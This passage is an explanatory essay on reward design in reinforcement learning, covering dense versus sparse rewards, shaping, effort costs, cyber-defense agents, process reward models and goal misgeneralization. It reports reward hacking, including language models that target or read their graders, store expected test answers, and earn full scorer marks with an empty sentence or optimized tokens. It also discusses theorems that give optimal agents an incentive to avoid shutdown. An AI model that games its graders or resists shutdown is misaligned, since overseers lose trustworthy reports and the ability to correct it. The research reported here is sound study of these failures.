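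The same rule limits the total number of steps. Let U(s) be the highest value in state s. A step from s to s′ lowers one entry by 1 + U(s) − U(s′). The U terms cancel along the agent's path, much like the potentials in the proof for shaping, so the total fall equals the number of steps. In the example, ten presses lower the six entries by a total of ten.

No entry can fall below minus the number of steps on the shortest route through that action. With S states, there are at most S² state-action pairs, and each entry can fall by at most S, so the agent reaches the goal in at most about S³ steps. On the 20-advance chain, the entries can fall by at most 630 in total. Pressing "return" in cell 0, which leaves the agent where it is, can add at most 20 more steps.

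A designer can get the same exploration without a time penalty by starting the values at 1, the highest possible return. Koenig's *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997) proves that a discounted agent with these initial values and only the goal reward behaves identically to the agent with the time penalty until it first reaches the goal, if both break ties the same way. Potential-based shaping is likewise a change to the reward that has the same effect as a change to the initial values.

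*The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) also showed that agents can save steps by learning what their actions do. Their earlier workshop paper, *Exploration with and without a Map*, described an environment with S states where any algorithm that starts without this knowledge can need (S³ − S)/6 steps. The cubic worst case is therefore unavoidable for such algorithms, but learning what actions do helps in other environments. In one with 101 states, ordinary Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version that remembers where each action led and takes the shortest known route to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

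The proofs for Q-learning cover only deterministic environments and the time until the first success. Koenig warns that when transitions involve chance, a few unlucky outcomes can make an action look worse than it is, and a greedy agent may then never try it again. A penalty for each time step also gives little help to algorithms that compare whole attempts, because failed attempts of equal length get the same total reward. This fits the robot experiments with minimum-time tasks, where learning depended on how often the untrained policy reached the target.

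#### How a time cost changes behavior

A fixed penalty per step and discounting both give the agent a reason to hurry, but they can favor different routes when a route's length is random. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, and another takes 2 or 19 with equal probability. At γ = 0.9, the discounted goal reward is worth about 0.39 on the first route and 0.53 on average on the second, so the agent prefers the second. With an undiscounted penalty per step, it prefers the first, because the second takes 10.5 steps on average.

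A per-step penalty can also make failure attractive if failure ends the episode. An agent that loses 1 per step and receives no other reward loses less by walking 3 steps into lava than by walking 20 steps to a goal. If reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and the penalty were 0.01 per step, the lava would be the better option only if the goal were more than 100 steps farther away than the lava. A designer can prevent this problem by penalizing the failure itself.

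### Effort costs

In the continuous mountain car task, the engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build speed. If this takes 100 steps at full throttle, the penalty for effort subtracts only 10 from the reward of 100 for reaching the top, so reaching the top still earns more than standing still.

An agent that has never reached the top can't know this. Over 1,000 unsuccessful steps, full throttle brings a total penalty of 100, random throttle about 33, and standing still none. In the agent's experience, less throttle always means a smaller penalty, but using less throttle also makes it less likely to find the top.

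The same trap explains the effort-cost result on the chain. The agent's first "advance" lowers that button's value in cell 0 to −0.01. If the agent later presses "return" in another cell, it goes back to cell 0, where "return" is still worth 0, and presses "return" forever. It avoids this only if it happens to advance in each of the 19 remaining cells on its first visit.

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) found this trap in simulated robots that had to swing up a pole on a cart, walk on two legs or run on four. It compared policies that could choose any size of action, policies limited to full forward, off and full reverse, and policies with only full forward and full reverse. All three types did about equally well with dense rewards. With sparse rewards and no effort cost, all three also learned the pole and walking tasks.

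When Seyde and colleagues added an effort cost to the sparse rewards, the first two types minimized their effort and never solved the tasks. Only the policies without an "off" option succeeded. Since all their actions were the same size, the effort cost was in effect a time cost and didn't discourage them from acting. The failures came from combining a sparse reward with an effort cost, since agents could learn with either one alone.

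#### What happens without an effort cost

Leaving out the effort cost can lead to the opposite extreme, in which a motor runs at full power in one direction and then the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Seyde and colleagues explain it with a result from control theory. Suppose the effect of an action a, between −1 and 1, is proportional to its size. Let w be the value of its effect on future rewards per unit of a, and c(a) its effort cost. At each moment, the best action maximizes

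w·a − c(a)

With no cost, this is a straight line in a, so the best action is always at one end of the range unless w is exactly 0. The form of the cost changes the answer:

| Effort cost c(a) | Best action if w = 0.6 | Best action if w = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Size of a | 0 | 1 |
| a² | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A penalty proportional to the size of the action adds an "off" setting, while a squared penalty leads to graded actions. The theory is for continuous time, but Seyde and colleagues found that the time steps in their simulations were short enough for it to be a good approximation.

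In tests of PPO, SAC and two other algorithms on standard simulated tasks, agents restricted to full forward and full reverse generally did as well as unrestricted ones. Unrestricted agents also tended to learn to use extreme actions. In the pole task, which penalizes effort, the unrestricted agent used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to keep it balanced.

Such switching may be optimal in a simulator but can waste energy and wear out a physical robot. To reduce it, Seyde and colleagues penalized walking and running robots for large actions and for sudden changes between actions. The second penalty required adding the previous action to the state. The movements became smaller and smoother, but the robots handled disturbances only slightly better, and the four-legged one did worse on its original reward.

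#### Limits instead of prices

Designers can also impose a hard constraint, such as capping the torque of each motor or having the agent maximize the task reward while keeping its average effort below a set budget. An agent within the budget gains nothing by reducing its effort further, so it has no incentive to stand still. But capping torque at half its maximum doesn't prevent on-off control, because the agent can switch between half power forward and half power in reverse. Limiting how fast the torque can change would prevent this.

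Using constraints also means choosing numbers. If the torque cap or effort budget is too low, the mountain car can't reach the top, however well the agent explores. With an effort penalty, the agent can still use more effort when reaching the goal is worth the penalty, provided that it has already found the goal.

### Penalties for particular actions

On the 20-advance chain, penalizing "return" makes learning fastest because the designer has already identified the wrong button. The agent presses it at most once in each cell, since the penalty then makes it worth less than "advance", which is still worth 0 there. The designer can use the time cost without knowing which button is wrong, but learning can take almost three times as many steps.

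A designer rarely knows which actions are wrong in every state, and usually penalizes an action that is undesirable in most states but not all. The agent may then avoid the action even where it is needed. It may also find another action with the same effect, such as knocking over a vase with its elbow when the designer penalized only pushing it by hand.

Even with the penalty, the agent will take the action if it gains enough by doing so. Removing the action from the agent's list of options rules it out completely. Some agents, like the cyber-defense agents in the next section, use such actions sparingly without a penalty.

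### When the environment changes

A reward for particular actions can become wrong when the environment changes. In the swapped-buttons example, a reward for pressing one button ended up rewarding the wrong movement. Fu and colleagues studied a less obvious version of this problem, which arises when a program infers a reward from demonstrations.

Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, including any that differ from the true reward by potential-based shaping. If the inferred reward can depend only on the state and action, the program has to average the shaping over the possible next states:

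r̂(s, a) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The average E uses the transition probabilities of the demonstration environment. If those probabilities change, the average no longer matches where the agent goes, so the potentials stop canceling.

In the shaped 20-advance chain, "advance" adds 1 and "return" in cell k adds −k, as before. If someone swaps what the two buttons do but keeps the reward for each button, the agent can stay in cell 0 and earn 1 per step forever by pressing "advance", which now sends it to cell 0. Pressing "return" now moves it forward, but walking to the end this way incurs penalties totaling 190. A reward that uses the actual next state gives 1 for moving forward with either button, so its potentials still cancel.

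This second kind of reward is also a counterexample to Fu and colleagues' theorem that only rewards based on the current state can work under all transitions. Potential-based shaping is safe under any transitions if the program computes it from the state the agent actually reaches. The warning against shaping still holds for rewards of the form r(s, a).

Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by making their program learn two functions:

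g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms absorb the shaping, and only g serves as the reward in the new environment. If the transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward up to a constant at the ideal solution.

#### The ant with two disabled legs

The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant". Their program inferred a reward from demonstrations of the ant running forward. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The table gives average scores over five runs.

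| What the ant used after the change | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on their state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on a state-only reward from an older method | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on a state-action reward from the older method | −44.8 |
| Old policy copied from the demonstrations | −58.8 |

The ant learned to turn its body and crawl with its hind legs when trained on the new method's state-only reward, whereas it never moved forward with the alternatives. Restricting the reward to states was not enough, since the older method failed with that restriction too. Even with the new method's state-only reward, the ant scored only about 41% as high as it did when trained on the true reward.

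Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On an unchanged two-legged running task, the state-only version scored 891.9, while the version that could use actions scored 1,839.8.

Some action terms can still transfer well despite these results. If the designer wants to save energy, a penalty on energy use is still correct after the robot loses two legs. Action terms become a problem when the designer uses an action as a proxy for its consequences, because those can change.

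### Harmful means to a good state

A common objection to state-only rewards is that the end state can be good even if the agent did something harmful to reach it. Suppose a robot earns 1 for putting a box on a shelf, and a vase is in the way. The robot gets the same reward whether it goes around the vase or through it, and if it is also penalized for taking longer, it will prefer to go through the vase when that is faster. A penalty for hitting the vase would give the robot a reason to go around.

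The concern extends to the agent's influence over its surroundings. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which behavior is optimal for most reward functions defined on states. It defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best return the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

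The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose going left leads to one state where the agent can stay, and going right leads to three. Whenever left is better, swapping the left state's reward with that of a state on the right makes right better. Left is therefore better in at most half of the ways to distribute the same rewards among the states. If the four rewards are different and the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, right is optimal in three-quarters of the arrangements.

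The result applies to sparse rewards too. Suppose an agent can stay in any of 1,000 ordinary states or enter a shutdown state that it can't leave. If the designer puts a reward of 1 in one of these 1,001 states and 0 in the rest, an agent that maximizes its average reward should avoid shutdown in 1,000 of the 1,001 cases. If the task ends when the agent reaches its goal, it has an incentive to avoid shutdown only until then.

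Keeping options open can also prevent harm. Turner and colleagues point out that breaking a vase reduces what the agent can do later, so optimal policies will tend not to break it immediately. The same tendency also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since that would limit its later actions too.

These theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but learned policies are rarely optimal. The theorems also count all arrangements of rewards equally, while designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

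A state-only reward can still penalize harms, because a harm is often a state too. The designer can subtract reward if a vase is broken, a person is injured or an off switch is disabled. The penalty applies however the robot causes the harm, even if it knocks the vase over with its elbow. But the robot may learn about the penalty only by breaking a few vases in training, which is a reason to use a hard constraint when the harm is serious.

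Penalizing a harmful state also differs from penalizing a harmful action when someone else might cause the harm. A robot that loses reward whenever a vase is broken has a reason to protect the vase from the cat, but also to lock the owner out of the room. If the robot loses reward only for breaking the vase, it has no reason to interfere with the cat or the owner.

The reply doesn't cover harmful means that leave no trace, like the violent push that moves a box to the right place, unless the designer adds a record of the action to the state.

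## Whether dense rewards are exploited more

A dense reward usually has more parts than a sparse one, so its designer has more chances to make a mistake that an agent can exploit. Agents have exploited many dense rewards, including the one that sent the bicycle in circles. But most of these rewards had another fault, either a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly or a learned model that overrated behavior the agent found, so the evidence against density itself is weaker.

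### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if an agent can switch from some policy π′ to another policy π and earn more proxy reward while doing worse at the task. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can never make the agent do worse at the task.

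In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may skip the kitchen, but the proxy is unhackable because earning more proxy reward never means cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more proxy reward by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms.

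This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. When policies can involve chance, almost no proxies are unhackable. Suppose three policies have true returns of 1, 0.6 and 0, and proxy returns of 1, 0.4 and 0. Both rewards rank them in the same order. A fourth policy tosses a coin at the start and then follows either the best or the worst of the three. Its expected return is 0.5 under both rewards, so the proxy ranks it above the middle policy and the true reward ranks it below.

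Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over all policies that can choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds for only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. Finite sets of policies allow other unhackable pairs, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem for finite sets by excluding those in which the policies differ along only one dimension. The exception for finite sets offers little protection in practice, because algorithms such as PPO train policies that choose actions at random.

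Potential-based shaping passes the test because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Most hand-made shaping fails, even when it leaves the best policy unchanged, as the penalty of 0.1 for pressing "return" did on the ten-cell chain. At γ = 0.9, a policy that presses "return" 90% of the time in cell 1 and always advances elsewhere has an expected return of 0.23 under the task reward and −0.25 with the penalty. A policy that repeatedly walks to cell 9 and then goes back gets 0 and −0.07. An agent trained with the penalty could therefore raise its reward by switching from the first policy to the second, which never reaches the end.

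The theorem applies to sparse proxies as much as to dense ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, because their definition counts pairs of policies that training may never visit and differences too small to matter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and should include a threshold for how far the true reward must fall.

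### Rewards that people and language models write

In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards for nine settings, and according to Skalse and colleagues, agents hacked them in five. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so testing a less thoroughly trained agent would not have revealed the problem.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people come to write flawed rewards. They recruited 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning and gave them a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent in the grid has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty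 on each step.

Each participant chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so all the rewards were state-only. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have defined the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

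One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 per step. An agent that sets out for food nine steps away has only a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and it loses 1 on every step that it is both hungry and thirsty.

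Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Like the bicycle agent, the drinking agent exploits a subgoal reward that it can collect repeatedly. If the participant had used 0.3 as a potential for not being thirsty, the agent would have gained 0.3 once by drinking and lost it when it became thirsty again.

Trial and error may not reveal such a flaw. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning agents trained on them performed the task. The rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A designer who tests a reward on one learner therefore finds out little about how it will work with another.

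Language models make similar mistakes when they write rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write shaping rewards for a grid task in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of these rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every forward move, so 50 moves added up to about as much as the reward for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. This bonus depended on the agent's action, but the state-only rewards in the food-and-water task had the same flaw.

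On the same task, hand-made bonuses raised success from 2.3% with the sparse reward alone to 100%. These bonuses came with no guarantee, but someone had tuned their sizes. Wang and colleagues also point out that an agent can't accumulate a bonus it can earn only once per episode, though the bonus may still change which route the agent prefers. On a task with four rooms and no intermediate subgoals, the sparse reward did better than every shaped reward, with 27.2% success compared with 17.7% for the hand-made bonuses.

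### Five rewards for defending a network

A fair comparison needs a measure of performance that is independent of the rewards. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks and recorded the largest number of machines the attacker controlled at any moment during each step. A count at the end of the step would miss a machine that the attacker took over and the defender immediately restored.

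In the simpler of their two simulators, Yawning Titan, the network is a line of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed machine, attacks on 90% of steps and never fails. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. Bates and colleagues compared five rewards:

- **Sparse positive:** +1 when no machine is compromised.
- **Sparse negative:** −1 when every machine is compromised.
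- **Sparse positive-negative:** both of the above.
- **Dense:** −1 for each compromised machine.
- **Dense with action penalties:** the dense reward, minus 0.5 for restoring a machine and 0.25 for placing a decoy.

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, has 13 machines in three subnetworks and 145 possible actions. The attacker starts among the users' machines and moves through the company's servers toward an operational server. In this simulator, the positive reward also requires the attacker to still be among the users' machines, and the negative reward applies when the attacker disrupts the operational server. The simulator's standard reward is dense and includes action penalties.

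Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting, and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. The Yawning Titan results average over five network sizes and three orders of play (attacker first, defender first or random). Lower numbers are better.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, PPO | Yawning Titan, DQN | MiniCAGE, PPO | MiniCAGE, PPO, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
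| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 5.98 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense | 6.29 | 3.80 | not tested | not tested |
| Dense with action penalties | 6.21 | 5.44 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Of the two dense rewards in Yawning Titan, only one includes action penalties, so comparing them separates the effect of the penalties from the effect of density. With PPO, adding the penalties made almost no difference. With DQN, they seemed to hurt only in the 50-machine networks, where the number of compromised machines was 11.14 without penalties and 20.63 with them. In smaller networks, agents with the penalties did as well or slightly better.

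#### Hard to learn from, or easy to exploit?

The dense rewards led to worse defense, but the agents were probably not exploiting them. When the attacker moved first, PPO agents with the sparse positive reward learned to restore a machine on every step, and the network was clean at the end of each step. In a 100-step episode, that policy would have scored 0 under the dense reward and −50 with the action penalties. Agents trained on those two rewards averaged −493 and −658, respectively. They did badly even on the rewards they were trained on, so the problem was in learning.

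The cause is unclear, but Bates and colleagues ruled out the sign of the reward as the main explanation. On a ten-machine network, a reward of +1 for each clean machine did about as badly as −1 for each compromised one, and a sparse reward of 0 or −1 did about as well as 1 or 0. The size of the reward may matter more. They found that adding a constant to the sparse reward could disrupt PPO, because large errors in its value estimates outweighed the policy updates. A dense reward on a 50-machine network can produce much larger values, and the study did not tune the algorithms for each reward.

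The best sparse rewards were also unusually easy to earn. Every episode starts with a clean network, which is the goal state, so an untrained agent can earn the positive reward early. These rewards are sparse in the sense that they ignore most differences between states, but an untrained agent may still receive them often. The sparse negative reward, by contrast, becomes rarer as the defender improves.

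An earlier version of the study, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), includes a setting where the positive reward is rare. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the network can be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker was idle, which happens 10% of the time. In this setting, with 50 machines, agents trained on the sparse positive reward allowed an average of 12.68 compromised machines, compared with 8.30 for the dense reward.

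#### Mixed results in the second simulator

In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward had only a small advantage on average, and its worst cases were worse. The attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode under the sparse reward and 0.03 times under the standard reward. The standard reward subtracts 10 for each disruption, whereas the independent score treats the server like any other machine, so which agents did better depends on how much the server matters.

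The standard reward may still have misdirected its agents through the relative sizes of its penalties. The penalty for restoring a machine is 1, the same as for leaving a user's machine compromised for ten steps. Agents trained on this reward restored 86 machines per episode, but only 16 of these were users' machines, even though the attacker has to pass through those first. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward had no penalty for restoring machines, yet they did it only 66 times per episode, including 63 times on users' machines. They restored fewer machines because they contained the attack early. MiniCAGE had no dense reward without action penalties, so it isn't possible to tell from its results how much of the difference came from density.

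Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default for this kind of defense, where the task begins in the goal state. They do not claim that sparse rewards are better for all tasks, because few others begin there.

### Step scores that add up

Dense rewards for language models often score each step of a solution. If a process reward model gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and the training algorithm adds up the scores, a longer solution can earn more than a shorter one of the same quality. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that models could earn very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps. In an example from *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored highly, and never solved the problem.

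Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. The first, Clip, caps each step's score. If the cap is zero, good steps add nothing and bad ones subtract, so a model can't gain by adding steps. The second, Delta, uses the differences between neighboring scores. When the algorithm adds these up, the scores in the middle cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping.

*Stop Summation* introduces a method called PURE, which replaces the sum with a minimum. The credit for step t is the lowest score among that step and all later ones:

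Gₜ = min(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. The model then pads it by writing the first step three more times, and each copy also scores 0.9.

| How the scores combine | Original solution | Padded solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Sum of the changes from step to step | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Padding doubles the sum but does not change the other two totals. Taking the minimum also limits the damage from one overrated step, because a high score can't make up for a low one later. In the example from *Stop Summation*, summing made the thinking steps more likely even though the solution was wrong. Taking the minimum made every step less likely, especially the first incorrect step, whose likelihood fell the most.

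### Scores that are wrong

These repairs do not help if the model can find answers that the scorer overrates. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. The reward was the last step's score with a scorer from Skywork and the lowest step score with one from Qwen, rather than the sum of the step scores.

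With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the model's accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen scorer detects errors, and this sentence contains none. Taking the minimum score can't prevent this, because an answer without mistakes has no low score, even if it doesn't solve the problem.

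The small model solved almost none of these problems before training, so it had little accuracy to lose. The experiment still shows that scores can rise from low to nearly perfect without better answers. Some of the gain came from wording alone. On new problems, training with the Skywork scorer raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, erasing about 43% of the gain.

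They also searched directly for text that would make the scorers give incorrect solutions high scores. Adding 100 optimized tokens to incorrect solutions raised the score from the smaller Skywork model from 0.237 to 0.954. On new problems, the same tokens raised it from 0.305 to 0.924. A larger Skywork scorer was much harder to exploit this way, and the search failed against the Qwen scorer. But ordinary reinforcement learning had found the empty sentence that earned full marks from the Qwen scorer, so a scorer that resists this search can still be exploited in training.

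### Step scores in video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested step scores alongside an outcome reward. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers with software tools. The tasks were choosing shots, putting them in order, trimming them, and a "fine cut" that adds sound and transitions. The fine cut was by far the longest, taking the untrained model 87 turns on average. An outcome score judged the finished work, and a separate language model scored each turn. The credit for a turn was

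A = A_outcome + λ·A_process

The process term compares the turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same point. One training version kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates, while another lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30. The table shows results on films not used in training.

| Training | Fine-cut score | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
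| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Step scores with a fixed weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Step scores with a fading weight | 0.293 | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising late in training while the outcome score fell. The model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often reached its limit before delivering anything. When choosing shots, it scored 0.482, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and about the same as choosing every shot (0.478).

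This failure differs from the padded solutions because each process score affected only its own turn and was not added to the others. It probably happened because another look at the footage seems sensible at almost any point, so the judge could approve each inspection separately even though together they used up the budget.

Fading the weight on the step scores kept most of their benefit and removed most of their harm. The improvement over the outcome reward was largest on the fine cut. In the untrained model's attempts at this task, the judge rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad, so a single score for the whole attempt gave many turns the wrong credit. On the three shorter tasks, the fading step scores barely helped, averaging 0.568 against 0.559 for the outcome reward.

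Zhao and colleagues also tried self-distillation, which gives feedback on every token. When the teacher saw suggestions for each turn, the overall score fell from 0.284 to 0.044, and the model's attempts became very short. This method used no reward, so dense feedback can fail badly without reward hacking.

### What density contributes

The comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of reward density suggest that exploitation has other causes. In the MiniGrid study, the naive bonus and the straight-line potential were both dense, but only the naive bonus failed in every run. Unlike the potential, it did not cancel when the agent went back.

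Learned reward models can also fail when they give only one score per answer, as DeepSeek found with its helpfulness model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write longer or more flattering answers because reward models trained on human preferences gave such answers higher scores.

Dense rewards do make a small error more harmful when the scores are summed. If a scorer overrates some behavior by ε and judges each attempt once, the model gains at most ε. If the scorer judges each of H steps, the model can gain εH. An error of 0.02 is negligible next to a goal reward of 1, but over 200 steps it adds up to 4. If the scores are used as a potential, the errors at intermediate steps cancel. If each attempt receives its minimum step score, the model gains no more than the largest error on a single step. Neither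 method helps when that single error is large, as it was for the empty answer.

Gradually reducing the weight of the dense reward to zero removes the incentive to exploit it, whatever its flaw, but some habits may remain. After the weight reached zero, the video-editing model still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on outcomes.

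## Whether a sparse reward is itself a proxy

Once a designer removes every dense term and action term, the reward is a single test of the result. The argument for such a reward assumes that R = U, which holds only if the test is right in every situation the agent can bring about. Even if the test is always right, the agent may learn to pursue something else that coincided with the reward during training.

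### Tests and sensors

Human evaluators approved the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The program fitted a reward function to these choices instead of using one written by hand. To fix the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

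The fitted reward was not sparse, because it scored the robot's behavior throughout the attempt. But a sparse reward of 1 for a completed grasp would have had the same fault if it were judged from the same camera angle.

Automatic tests for language models have similar gaps. A test of a program checks a limited set of inputs, so a program that stores the expected answers can pass without solving the problem. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an analysis from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says that current models routinely write such programs and take other unintended actions to score well.

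Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured such behavior in two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The models' final actions targeted the grader, the program that scores their work, in 39–42% of attempts. In up to a third of attempts, they looked for the grader or read it. The tasks were designed to bring out this behavior, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

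Newer models also cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI models. Using one of its standard setups, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

#### Why hard tasks make a weak test worse

A pass-or-fail reward treats a genuine solution and a false pass identically. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt and stumbles on an exploit with probability e. The share of its rewarded attempts that are exploits is then

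e / (p + e)

With e at 0.1%, the share depends almost entirely on how hard the problem is:

| Chance of a genuine solution | Share of rewarded attempts that are exploits |
|---|---|
| 15.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

If training makes all passing attempts more likely by the same factor, this share stays the same while both kinds of pass become more common. An exploit that works on many problems can spread faster, because each success also makes it more likely on the others. Training with a test that is adequate for easy problems can therefore reinforce mostly cheating on hard ones, where a sparse reward already helps least.

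#### What else the model learns

Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models more likely to misbehave in situations unlike those in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The rewarded behavior then conflicts less with the model's instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalize badly.

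### The coin at the end of the level

A reward can also be correct on every step of training and still produce an agent with the wrong goal. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles that kill it on contact and reach a coin at the far right. The game can generate a practically unlimited number of different levels. Collecting the coin ends the level and gives the only reward, so the reward is sparse and state-only.

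In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game with PPO. The agents saw only the screen and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in new levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The arm that learned to reach for red things is another example. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level, just as the red disc always coincided with the target in the arm's training.

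The success rate alone can hide the failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found that it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. When the coin wasn't directly in its path, the agent ran past it.

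#### Varying the training levels

Langosco and colleagues repeated the training with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

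Some goals need more varied training. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a mouse for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. These agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

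The algorithm's biases also affect which goal the agent learns. In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow color more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments and also found that salient features influence what agents pursue.

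#### Proxies that the agent makes for itself

A sparse reward may even lead the agent to learn a denser proxy of its own. Langosco and colleagues tested this in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent made detours to collect keys it could never use.

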